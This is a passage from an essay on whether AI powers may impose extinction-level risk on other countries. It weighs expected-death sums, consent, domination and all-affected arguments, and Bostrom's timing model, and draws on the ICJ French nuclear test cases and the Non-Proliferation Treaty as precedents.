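He does not treat this sum as decisive. Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slim chance of heaven outweighs any earthly cost, also multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous stake, and decision theorists have never agreed on when this is legitimate. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once put the number of people who might yet live on Earth at a conservative $10^{16}$, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into 10 billion expected deaths. Some of his larger estimates, which allow for settling other galaxies, would make even a risk of $10^{-30}$ intolerable, which would rule out everyday acts such as crossing the street. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, raises a different objection in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, arguing that a single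 objective number of this sort cannot capture everything that matters about a risk, least of all in ethics.

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person name their "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the sake of continuing AI development. Aaronson set his own at 2%, reasoning that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from some of them. Häggström declines to give a figure, saying only that his limit is far above $10^{-30}$ and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

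He does warn against applying the number to one model at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, the next Claude and the next Chinese model, and the risks accumulate as they did for the ten developers in the tiering argument. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity's chance of surviving is below one half. A Faust parameter therefore makes sense only as a limit on the total risk from AI development, which no single company or government controls.

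Aaronson can accept a 2% risk of catastrophe on his own behalf, but it is hard to see how he could accept it for someone in Lagos who would accept at most 0.01%.

### Where the expected deaths fall

China has about 17% of the world's people and the United States a little over 4%, so about 79% live elsewhere. Roughly 6,300 of the 8,000 expected deaths in Häggström's calculation would therefore be among people outside both countries.

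A government might ignore deaths abroad when it decides how much risk to accept. Suppose, for illustration, that officials would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in exchange for a new model. If they counted everyone, they would accept a probability of extinction of up to 1,000 in 8 billion, or one in 8 million. If the US government counted only Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, it would accept a probability $1/0.042\approx24$ times higher, about one in 340,000. The expected toll would then be nearly 24,000 deaths worldwide, 1,000 of them American. The factor for China, which has a larger population, is about 6.

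A good reply is that extinction would kill the people building the model too. At a risk of one in 340,000, an American is as likely to die as a Kenyan, and if each American finds the model's benefits worth that risk, it doesn't matter that Americans are relatively few. The factor of 24 arose because the example reduced the number of people bearing the risk without reducing the benefit.

The correction is easy to write down. Let $B$ be the total benefit of a model, measured in the number of expected deaths it would be worth, and $N$ the number of people in the world. An impartial body accepts any probability up to $B/N$. Now let $q$ be the building state's share of the world's people and $s$ its share of the benefit. If its government counts only its own citizens, on both sides of the ledger, it accepts up to

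$$\frac{sB}{qN},$$

which is $s/q$ times the impartial limit. If the benefit spreads evenly over the world, $s$ equals $q$, and a selfish government chooses the same limit as an impartial one. If the United States kept all of the benefit the factor would be 24, and if it kept half, 12. Everyone else, sharing the other half among 96% of humanity, would want a limit of about half the impartial one.

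The excluded states can object that they run the same risk of extinction as the AI powers' own citizens for a smaller share of the gain. Part of that gain may be impossible to share, because some of what Washington and Beijing hope to get from frontier AI is power over other states, and to the extent that they get it, those states lose. The risk is equal only in the case of extinction. The deaths from a pathogen that killed fifty million people would be spread unevenly, and the countries with weak hospitals that worried Ryan would probably suffer more than their share.

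### Hansson's dilemma

In medicine, informed consent means that a doctor explains the risks, the patient agrees or refuses, and a refusal is final. Häggström reports that Hansson, in a 2006 article, found this hard to apply to large projects. If every affected person must agree, each has a veto, which amounts to a ban on any project that affects many people. Under any weaker rule, some people must bear the risk without being able to opt out, and Hansson does not think the word "consent" applies in that case.

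Giving every person a veto over a training run would come close to banning it. If only one in a million of the world's 8 billion people refused, there would be 8,000 refusals. Unanimous agreement could still be unlikely if governments held the veto instead. If each of 190 governments had a 99% chance of agreeing, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them agreed would be $0.99^{190}$, about 15%.

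One way out of the dilemma is to deny that imposing a risk is wrong in itself. Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people may run somebody over on the way to work or pass on the flu by talking, so it is hard for them to object to AI merely because it raises other people's risk of death without being hypocrites. This is a fair objection to a blanket right never to face a risk. According to Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, many philosophers believe in some such right but run into well-known puzzles when they try to define it. Smith proposes separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A careful driver might kill someone, but something unusual would have to go wrong first. Häggström, by contrast, thinks a superintelligent machine may well develop goals of its own unless its makers succeed in preventing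 it, so disaster would need no unusual accident. Many AI researchers would disagree with him, more about how such machines would behave than about ethics.

Hansson has a different test for the everyday cases, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving passes because all drivers endanger one another and all get to use the roads. Frontier AI in its present form has trouble passing. Kenyans do not impose any comparable risk on Americans, and the advantage they can expect depends on other people's decisions about access. A better system might pass, and philosophers have proposed several ways of building one.

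### Consent through representatives

Häggström concludes that the medical notion of consent does not fit and asks instead for collective consent with democratic legitimacy. This would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters understood it, and he sees neither condition being met. In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, he concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would be a blanket prohibition, which even he finds a bit much, and asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

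Hansson's complaint still applies, because the minority has not agreed to the risk. Within a country, people mostly accept being bound by the decisions of a government they voted against, even when it raises taxes or goes to war, because a common procedure gives it that authority. No such procedure covers the whole world. An Indonesian who votes with the losing side in Indonesia has a long history with the winners and another election coming. Someone outvoted by a world majority on a training run has neither, and if the run goes badly enough, no later vote will be possible.

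Consent also has to be informed to count for much, and informed consent would be hard to get. Given how much evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, perhaps for good reasons, a parliament voting on the next model would have to decide without seeing important evidence about its risks.

The collective consent proposal does put the burden of persuasion on the developer, who would have to convince the public before starting. At present, anyone who thinks a model is too dangerous must convince its developer, or a court or regulator after the fact.

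### Freedom from domination

A different account looks at the relationship between whoever imposes the risk and whoever bears it, rather than at consent. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) begins with residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 were throwing rocks at experimental self-driving cars and slashing their tyres. A car had nearly hit one resident's ten-year-old son. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," the resident's wife said. The boy was unharmed, and the trials eventually stopped. Most people would still say that the company had wronged the family, but it is difficult to explain how.

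Maheshwari and Nyholm draw their answer from republican political theory, chiefly the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom freedom means that nobody holds unchecked power over you. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master chooses to let him, so republicans conclude that he is not free. Power is dominating when its holder can use it at will and with impunity. Imposing a risk in that way makes another person's safety depend on the imposer's will, which wrongs that person even if the harm never comes.

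The account fits the summer of 2026 rather well. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, nobody outside the company was in a position to object. It is less clear whether OpenAI acted with impunity, because California is suing and the European Commission can now fine developers. Americans and Europeans therefore have some check on the company, though a slow one, while Kenyans have almost none. Maheshwari and Nyholm also describe how people in a dominated position learn to ingratiate themselves or to spend effort on avoiding harm. The European Union's months of pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos look like a mild example of this.

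Two parties can also dominate each other. If two drunk drivers are heading toward each other, each could kill the other, so on this account each dominates the other even though they are equals. This is close to how Hendrycks and colleagues describe the United States and China, except that the two governments can at least threaten each other. The excluded states are more like pedestrians, who are in danger from the drivers but pose little danger to them.

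The obvious objection is that the account condemns too many ordinary acts. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park, for example, subjects strangers to a risk at his own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this may be a reason not to throw it, but that the benefits of the game often outweigh that reason. In cases like Chandler's, they say, the promised benefits do not outweigh the complaint, though they assert this more than they argue for it. A defender of frontier AI could say that a cure for cancer is worth much more than a game of frisbee, and the account gives no way to judge whether that benefit would outweigh the complaint.

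Pettit's account of domination also concerns relations between adults. He does not claim that we owe babies freedom from domination, so the wrong of endangering the boy in Chandler, as opposed to his parents, may need another explanation, such as a duty of care. Extinction would kill every child alive and prevent any more from being born, so domination may not explain the most serious thing about it.

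### A say for everyone affected

An old maxim in the Codex of Justinian holds that what touches everyone needs everyone's approval. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) states the modern version, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. It illustrates the principle with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get better weather and others get worse storms. The countries that are harmed have no vote in Texas, so they send spies and, in one case, soldiers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect similar sabotage against AI data centres.

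The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he argues that people vote with their neighbours because neighbours used to be the people they interacted with most often, most deeply, over the widest range of matters and with the greatest certainty. Proximity is no longer a reliable guide to those things. Goodin suggests that distant people affected by only some of a state's laws could vote on just those laws, much as federations divide up their powers.

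Frontier AI illustrates the principle well but fits that chapter awkwardly, because a catastrophe would score badly on frequency and certainty. Goodin allows that a single unlikely encounter, such as one with an oncologist, may matter more than many routine ones, and extinction is the most extreme case of this.

The all-affected principle raises the problem of whether people with more at stake should have more votes. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, compares several criteria, one of which would weight each vote by how strongly the decision affects the voter. The problem is smaller when the decision carries a chance that everybody dies, because nearly everybody then has the same thing at stake, and one person, one vote is a decent approximation of weighted voting. That no longer holds when the decision is how to divide the profits, because people's stakes differ.

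In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known counterexample to the principle that people are entitled to a say in decisions that profoundly affect them. Four men propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer will shape all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it, because the decision is hers to make.

The excluded states can reply that a person killed by an AI system loses something he had a right to, unlike a rejected suitor. But this reply relies on the right to life, and being affected is only a sign that someone may be about to violate it. Fung and Gray allow for this modest use of the all-affected principle, as a tripwire that shows where to look. Anna Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, doubts that a vote is good protection, because an outnumbered minority can lose every ballot.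 In a world vote, a majority that wanted the benefits of AI could impose the risk on everyone else, and the losers could not appeal to the principle against it. Stilz also worries that a group that governs itself by its own values loses some of that self-government when outsiders who do not share those values get a vote.

David Miller's *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* raises a more basic objection. Setting a democracy's boundaries means settling three things at once: to whom its decisions apply, who may vote, and which issues are on the agenda. Miller finds that most writers have considered only who may vote, and that including everyone affected is not a satisfactory answer even to that question. In the AI case, the agenda is the contentious part. The US government would call a training run in Texas industrial policy. US interest rates and farm subsidies also affect foreigners,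 and an American might reasonably ask why the world should vote on AI but not on those. Someone has to decide that frontier AI is a matter for the world before the world can vote on it, and that decision cannot be made by the same vote.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, suggests that in an ideal world there might be no limit on who gets a vote, but there should still be limits on what they vote about. A right to vote on a short list of activities that could end in extinction would be easier to defend than a right to vote on American policy in general, but it would still need the American government's agreement.

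### Whether outsiders gain more than they risk

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, a person could rationally accept a large risk to reach it.

His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch they would have the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old for good, around 0.07% a year, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it lengthens the average life when

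$$(1-x)\cdot1400>40,$$

that is, whenever $x$ is below about 97%. If medicine gained only twenty years, the limit would be 33%. In many of the fuller models the best plan is to develop the technology fast and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

This is awkward for the excluded states, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Populations in poor countries are younger, but Bostrom judges that their people still have fewer years left on average because their lives are shorter. By his reckoning, the typical Kenyan should want an earlier launch than the typical American, and a Kenyan government that demanded a long halt might be working against its own citizens.

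The model gives everyone the treatment, however, and Bostrom expressly sets aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country would benefit more. Suppose that an outsider gets it with probability $a$ and otherwise lives out the usual 40 years. The condition becomes

$$(1-x)\,[1400a+40(1-a)]>40.$$

At a 10% chance of access to the treatment, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97% to 77%. At a 1% chance it falls to 25%, and with no access it is zero. The June export order is a reason not to take access for granted. But the correction is smaller than a critic might want, since even a 1% chance of the treatment justifies a one-in-four chance of everyone dying. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the 1,300th year of life is worth as much as the 40th. Bostrom recognizes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years,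 and he works through versions in which later years count for less. The recommended delays are longer in these versions, but the overall picture doesn't change much.

Häggström doubts that calculations of this kind capture what people want. If an ordinary person were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to a thousand, he does not expect the answer to be 95%, or even 1%. People also care about future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out by counting only the living. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not argue that counting only the living is the correct stance. In a second thread on the paper, apparently the same writer observes that real governments take a much narrower stance, because they care relatively little about people in other countries. That may be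 a fair defence of the paper, but the writer is also conceding the excluded states' complaint.

A related worry is that the people making the decision may accept more risk than is good for humanity. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. An ageing head of state or company founder who is likely to be among the first to receive life-extending treatments developed with AGI has an especially strong reason to hurry.

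Bostrom's comparison with surgery counts against him on consent, which, as Häggström points out, he does not discuss. Good odds are a reason to offer a competent adult an operation, but surgeons do not operate if the patient refuses. The people exposed to AI risk also disagree about timing. A healthy twenty-year-old and a man dying of heart failure want to take the risk at different times, but a decision to go ahead exposes them both.

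Bostrom's argument is a stronger objection to a binding halt. A halt enforced worldwide, with inspectors and perhaps with force, would also expose people to harm without their consent, because it would stop willing people from seeking a cure for what is killing them. Letting a disease run its course is not usually as bad as causing it, but preventing others from treating it is harder to justify. A halt therefore needs a justification that a dying person could at least understand.

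### Governments and the people they speak for

People exposed to catastrophic risk without their consent have a complaint as individuals, because they are the ones who would die. The claims to oversight, a veto or a halt belong to governments and correspond only loosely to that complaint.

Many excluded states are not democracies. If such a government agreed to a training run in exchange for early access to the model, its rulers might keep the benefits while its people bore the risk. Even elected governments can side with a powerful company. Terry Macdonald, also writing in Fung and Gray's collection, examines global supply chains such as mining, where local and national governments often answer more to the companies than to their own citizens. Macdonald concludes that the affected communities may bypass their governments and take a direct part in regulating the companies. This is hard to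 picture for eight billion people, though a citizens' assembly drawn by lot from the whole world would be one way to try.

Citizens of the AI powers have less say over the risk than their citizenship suggests. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, and although Americans can, they have not had an election decided by AI risk. The family in Chandler could vote against the government of the state that had welcomed the self-driving cars, but nobody consulted them. If the risk is wrong because people are not given a say, the AI powers may be wronging their own people, who make up 21% of humanity, as well as the other 79%.

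Some governments represent their people badly, which weakens the idea that states are the injured parties, but most of the outsiders' claim survives. An American who thinks a model is too dangerous can lobby Congress, vote and campaign for a state law. A Kenyan can do little to influence American policy except through her own government, however badly it represents her. Bad governments also represent their people better on some questions than on others. A dictator would die in an extinction like anyone else, so he has some reason to object on everyone's behalf to a reckless training run. His consent is much less trustworthy, because he can keep whatever he gets for it. He might also refuse in order to be paid.

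### Which remedy each view supports

Adding up expected deaths does not by itself support any remedy, because the result depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so the sum would favor building a model that ended malaria but was expected to kill 8,000. At a 10% risk of extinction, the expected toll is 800 million, and the sum clearly favors a halt unless it also counts the centuries of extra life that Bostrom suggests AI could bring.

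Requiring every individual's consent would support a binding halt, since unanimity is out of reach. Few people will want a halt on those grounds, because the same reasoning would have forbidden the railways. The interests of people not yet born provide a better argument. They cannot consent, vote or take part in diplomacy, and the agreement of the living may not cover them, so protecting them may require a rule that even a unanimous vote could not lift. Häggström now considers arguments about distant generations an impractical detour, because living people are in danger too. He is probably right that the danger to the living is more persuasive. But if everyone alive agreed to take the risk, it is hard to see what besides the interests of future people could justify continuing a halt.

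Freedom from domination supports demanding oversight. Maheshwari and Nyholm want the people at risk to have a role in the decision, a chance to contest it and a way to hold the risk-taker to account, and they do not think money alone would be enough. Information, inspection and consultation meet only some of these demands. If a training run can go ahead whatever Kenya says, Kenyans still depend on someone else's goodwill. But giving every state a veto would also allow domination, because a single government could then withhold a cure from the whole world, at will and with impunity. The account fits best with an independent body that hears objections from any state, gives its reasons, and can suspend a run when an objection is sound.

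The principle that everyone affected should have a say can support a veto or oversight, depending on how one reads it. Stilz defines it narrowly, as a right to take part through a vote or some other direct influence, which for frontier AI means a veto that states or peoples hold jointly. Stilz distinguishes this from the broader ideas that someone should consider the interests of those affected or let them plead their case, which amount to oversight. Readers persuaded by Nozick's example of the suitors or Miller's question about the agenda will probably accept only oversight.

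Collective consent goes further than a veto. A veto lets the run in Texas go ahead unless somebody objects in time, whereas collective consent prevents it from starting until enough representatives have agreed. The voting rule therefore matters a great deal. The seven most populous countries have just over half of the world's people, so a majority by population could consist of the two AI powers and five others. If each state had one vote, 97 of the 193 members of the United Nations would be enough, and the 97 smallest have less than 5% of the world's people.

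## The lawsuits against French nuclear tests in the Pacific

No assembly of the world's people decides which risks one country may impose on others, so exposed states have sometimes gone to court. On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each asked the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the air over the South Pacific. France carried out its last such test sixteen months later, and the Court never decided whether any of the tests had been lawful.

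### Where the fallout went

France exploded 41 weapons in the atmosphere at the atolls of Moruroa and Fangataufa in French Polynesia between July 1966 and September 1974. On 10 June 1966, it told New Zealand in a diplomatic note that it was taking every step to protect people near the site, and so all the more to protect people as far away as New Zealand. Three weeks later the first test, Aldebaran, sent fallout over the Gambier Islands within eleven hours. Using documents that France declassified in 2013, Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed (2021) found in *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* that nobody had warned the islanders, although officials had evacuated a visiting French minister before the cloud came. Rain then washed radioactive material into the islanders' drinking water. Officials who went to measure radioactivity in the food suggested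 that it might be necessary to understate the doses to keep the islanders' trust.

On 17 July 1974, six days after the last hearing and while the Court was still considering the case, France set off a test called Centaure. The cloud rose to 5,200 metres instead of the predicted 8,500, and the wind took it straight to Tahiti, where most of the territory's people lived. It arrived two days later in heavy rain, and again nobody told the population.

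The size of the doses is still disputed. French law limits the public's exposure from nuclear activities to 1 millisievert (mSv) a year. By the official figures, about 11,000 residents of French Polynesia received more than that in at least one year. Philippe and colleagues think the number could be 110,000, about 90% of the population. Much of the tenfold difference arises because many people's estimated doses are close to the limit. The team's best estimate of the Centaure dose for an adult in and around Papeete, the capital, is 0.94 mSv, and only the top of their range, 1.10 mSv, exceeds the limit. France's nuclear regulator, ASNR, redid the calculation in *Evaluation de l'exposition radiologique des populations tahitiennes aux retombées atmosphériques* (2025) and got between 0.4 and 5.6 mSv, depending on age and village. It describes its results as of the same order as those of both earlier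 studies.

Far less fallout reached other countries. Moruroa is some 6,000 kilometres from the Australian mainland. The UN's scientific committee on radiation recorded that atmospheric tests spread measurable amounts of radioactive material around the world, and Australia reported detecting fallout that it attributed to the French tests. France called the amounts infinitesimal and pointed out that radiation experts in Australia and New Zealand had found no danger to health.

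### What the two governments claimed

The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1973) lists five rights that New Zealand said France was violating. New Zealand said two of them belonged to every state, one against nuclear tests that produce fallout and one against unjustified contamination of the environment. If the Court had accepted these two, a country where no French fallout had landed might have been able to sue.

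The other claims concerned the tests' effects on New Zealand. It claimed a right that no radioactive material from the tests enter its territory, a right that any material that did enter cause no harm, "including apprehension, anxiety and concern", and a right to use the high seas without interference. Australia made a similar claim about its territory, arguing that fallout had arrived without its consent and that it was for Australia to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation.

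New Zealand's argument about benefit is close to Hansson's test for everyday risks. It argued that any extra radiation might do irreparable harm, so only a benefit could justify the exposure, and New Zealanders got none. Of the arguments in these cases, the claim about anxiety comes closest to a complaint about risk itself. A government that fears a training run in Texas can complain only about risk, because nothing has crossed its border.

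The French judge André Gros thought there had never been a genuine legal dispute. For ten years, he wrote, Australian governments had told France that its tests were unwelcome but had never called them unlawful. Australia changed its position in January 1973, soon after the Labor Party won an election on an anti-nuclear platform. Australia had also hosted British atmospheric tests in the 1950s. Hosting those tests weakens the claim that all states have a right to be free of such tests more than it weakens the claim about Australian territory, since a country may accept one ally's fallout and refuse another's.

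### An order that France ignored

In a letter of 16 May 1973, France told the Court that the Court was "manifestly not competent" and asked it to drop the case. France sent no lawyers and filed no pleadings. The Court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority in some form. In May 1966, six weeks before the first test, France had excluded disputes about national defence from its acceptance. Australia and New Zealand relied instead on a 1928 treaty for settling disputes peacefully, which France argued had lapsed with the League of Nations.

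The Court could issue a temporary order before deciding whether it had jurisdiction, as long as there seemed to be some basis for it. On 22 June 1973, by 8 votes to 6 in each case, it ordered that the French government should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian or New Zealand territory until the case was over. It was enough that the evidence did "not exclude the possibility" of irreparable damage to New Zealand, and the judges did not find that the fallout was dangerous. This standard is generous to people exposed to an uncertain danger, and for AI it would be easier to meet than proof of harm. But the judges applied it only to fallout on national territory. They saw no need for interim protection of New Zealand's other claims, including the rights it said all states held.

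France tested in July and August 1973, and again from June to September 1974. Australia called the tests a clear and deliberate breach. In January 1974 France withdrew from the 1928 treaty, which made new cases much harder to bring but did not end the existing ones.

### The promise that ended the case

By the time of the hearings in July 1974, France had started to say that it would soon stop testing in the atmosphere. The president's office announced on 8 June that after the summer's series France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions. Two days later, a note to New Zealand described the coming tests as the last of their type "in the normal course of events". On 25 July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference he had made clear that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric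 tests in 1975. He confirmed, when this was pointed out, that he had left out the phrase "in the normal course of events".

After the French foreign minister made a similar statement at the United Nations, Australia's attorney-general told the Australian Senate that the country had no legal protection against further tests. On 20 December 1974 the judges decided, by nine votes to six, that Australia did have legal protection.

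The International Court of Justice (1974) held that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound. The state need not put the promise in writing or get anything in return, and no other state has to accept it or even reply. The duty rests on good faith, as the duty to keep a treaty does, so other states may rely on the statement and are entitled to see it honoured. The Court found the necessary intention in the French statements taken together, above all the president's, and held that France had not kept an arbitrary power to change its mind. Australia had wanted the tests to end, and France now had a legal duty to end them, so the Court found that the dispute had disappeared and there was nothing left to judge. It disposed of New Zealand's case in the same way.

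France probably did not mean to bind itself legally. It had always maintained that it was breaking no rule, and it did not accept that the Court could hear the case. The judges wrote that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be interpreted restrictively, yet they held that France had taken on an obligation to the whole world through statements in a press conference and some interviews. They also declined to reopen the hearings so that the parties could comment on the later statements.

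Four of the six dissenters objected in a joint opinion that Australia had asked for both an order to stop the tests and a declaration that they were unlawful, and that the majority had treated the declaration as merely a means to the order. France's promise to stop did not affect China, which went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. A ruling that such tests were unlawful would not have bound China either, but every government with a complaint against China could have cited it.

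### New Zealand goes back

In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of eight underground tests. Without French consent New Zealand had little prospect of starting a new case, so it tried to revive the old one. The 1974 judgment allowed it to return to the court "if the basis of this Judgment were to be affected". New Zealand argued that the basis had been freedom from contamination. In 1974 people had believed underground tests were safe, but some experts now feared that further explosions could split Moruroa open and release the radioactive waste inside it. France answered that its move to underground testing had satisfied New Zealand's claim in 1974.

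New Zealand no longer asked only for a ban. As an alternative, it asked the Court to forbid the tests until France had carried out an environmental assessment showing that they would not contaminate the sea. This form of oversight could have stopped the tests, and it would have put the burden of proof on the party proposing to take the risk, as Häggström wants for AI. France exploded the first bomb on 5 September, six days before the hearings began.

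On 22 September 1995 the International Court of Justice dismissed New Zealand's request by 12 votes to 3. The court's *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995) explains that the earlier judgment rested only on France's promise about atmospheric tests, which France had kept. The judges therefore refused to consider the new evidence about the atolls or twenty years of new environmental law. They also dismissed requests to join the case from Australia, Samoa, Solomon Islands, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia. New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, said that the decision rested on "purely technical grounds" and had no bearing on the merits, according to The Independent. He was right, but the 1974 judgment in New Zealand's favour had also rested on technical grounds and left the merits undecided.

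France stopped testing in January 1996, after six of the eight planned tests, and signed the global test-ban treaty that September. It had carried out 193 tests in Polynesia, according to *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026), a report on compensation for the victims by the French parliamentary channel LCP. Most of those tests took place after the Court had found that the dispute no longer existed.

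### Why the atmospheric tests stopped

The order of events makes it hard to give the Court most of the credit for France's move to underground testing. France disobeyed the interim order twice. The final judgment cannot have caused the move, because France had announced it six months earlier and the judgment took that announcement as its starting point. The lawsuits may still have helped. On 2 May 1973, a week before Australia and New Zealand filed their cases, a French minister told parliament that the government did not envisage cancelling or changing its testing programme. Thirteen months later, the president's office announced the move underground.

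Judge Isaac Forster, who voted with the majority, did not think the proceedings had forced France to make its statements. He called the move to underground testing "a technical step forward which was due to occur". The French government gave the same explanation, but it would probably have done so even if it had given in to pressure. The explanation is also incomplete. France knew roughly how to test underground, having done so in the Algerian Sahara in the 1960s, and had been under pressure to switch for a decade, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up atmospheric tests by treaty in 1963. Drilling into an atoll was slower and more expensive than hanging a bomb from a balloon, and it is hard to see why France would have done it if nobody had objected to the fallout.

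Governments and campaigners in the Pacific had protested loudly against the tests. In mid-1973 New Zealand sent a frigate towards the test zone with a cabinet minister aboard. *World Court condemns French nuclear tests*, on the New Zealand culture ministry's NZHistory site, treats the interim order as one part of this long campaign and notes that France ignored it. The title is legally wrong, because the judges had said expressly that they were not prejudging the merits. But it probably reflects how the public understood the order, and the order's main effect may have been on public opinion.

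The most likely explanation is that pressure made France want to stop testing in the atmosphere, and underground testing let it do so without giving up the bomb. The Court then made France's promise to stop atmospheric tests harder to take back. Nobody knows how much the ruling mattered, because France could do the tests it needed underground and had no reason to break its promise.

### What this offers the excluded states

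Australia and New Zealand got what they most wanted, a halt to French atmospheric tests, but no court ruled that they were entitled to it. They gained no veto over testing, and New Zealand did not ask for anything like oversight until 1995, when its request failed. A state seeking a precedent against the AI powers could cite the case on when a state's promises are binding, but would find almost nothing in it on risk.

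Under the law on promises, if an American or Chinese president publicly promised not to train models beyond some limit, and meant to be bound, every other state could demand that the country keep the promise, even without a treaty or a vote in any legislature. A company's promise would not have that effect. But the rule also gives leaders a reason to word their promises vaguely, and the 1995 order shows how little a promise covers beyond its exact terms.

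The bigger difficulty is that France could move its tests underground. Fallout was a by-product that it was glad to do without, while the danger of frontier AI comes from the capability its developers are trying to build. The closest equivalent to testing underground might be a promise to stop releasing new models while continuing to train them in private. That would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

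The people who received the largest doses had no part in the lawsuits because only states can bring cases to the Court, and France represented French Polynesia. The territory's assembly, the Assemblée de la Polynésie française, complains in *Les polynésiens et les essais nucléaires* (2017) that the French state did not let it open an inquiry until 39 years after the first test. France passed a general compensation law only in 2010, and by 2017 it had paid 31 of 1,039 applicants. Officials then began rejecting people whose estimated dose was below 1 mSv a year, which is why the dispute over the estimates matters so much.

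On 1 December 2026, the French parliament voted to drop that threshold after the government tried and failed to rewrite the bill. It also reopened rejected claims but tightened some residence rules for Polynesia, according to Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026). LABRATS's *France Pass Landmark Legislation* (2026), citing the campaign group ICAN France, puts the number of people France had recognised and compensated until then at 1,545 for all its tests, including those in Algeria. The new law could cost €2.3 billion over 10 to 20 years, according to Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026).

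## The nuclear ban treaty as a demand by states without the weapons

Australia and New Zealand objected to fallout from French nuclear tests, which France could address by testing underground. Many more governments object to the nuclear arsenals themselves, which endanger them whether or not anyone is testing. Their case is the closest precedent for states with no say in frontier AI development, because nearly all of them had already agreed to forgo the weapons in return for promises from the states that kept theirs.

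### The promise in Article VI

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties agree never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment in Article VI that every party will "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

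The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty writes the tiering argument into law, and it has worked well at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine states have them today, and NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

The disarmament half of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was always weaker. Article VI sets no deadline and names nobody to judge whether a state is complying. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 the non-nuclear states could have made its renewal depend on progress toward disarmament. Instead, they extended it indefinitely in exchange for stronger reviews and fresh assurances. The world's arsenals did shrink, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today, but mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made deals with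 each other. According to *A Broken Bargain* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, states increasingly treat the treaty's duties as separate, although the non-nuclear states accepted theirs alongside an assurance that the nuclear states would pursue disarmament.

### Two attempts at the International Court of Justice

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court can give such an opinion without the consent of the states concerned, so the Assembly did not face the obstacle that Australia had faced with France. However, advisory opinions are not binding.

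In July 1996 the International Court of Justice found, by 11 votes to 3, that there was no comprehensive and universal ban on nuclear weapons as such. It also held that threatening or using them would generally break the laws of war, but that it could not reach a definite conclusion about a state acting in self-defence when its very survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this second finding, which passed on the casting vote of the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria. Three of the seven who voted against it thought the weapons unlawful in every case, so ten of the 14 judges thought their use at least generally unlawful.

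The exception concerns the survival of the state that fires the weapons. Nauru had argued that the law of neutrality forbids damage that spreads into a neutral country as much as it forbids invading one. The Court agreed that neutrality applies in a nuclear war but did not settle what it requires. The opinion therefore leaves open whether a state fighting for its survival may lawfully endanger the survival of other states.

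All 14 judges agreed that states must pursue disarmament negotiations, as Article VI says, and also bring them to a conclusion. That gave the non-nuclear states about as strong a legal statement as they could have hoped for, but the nuclear states did not start the negotiations.

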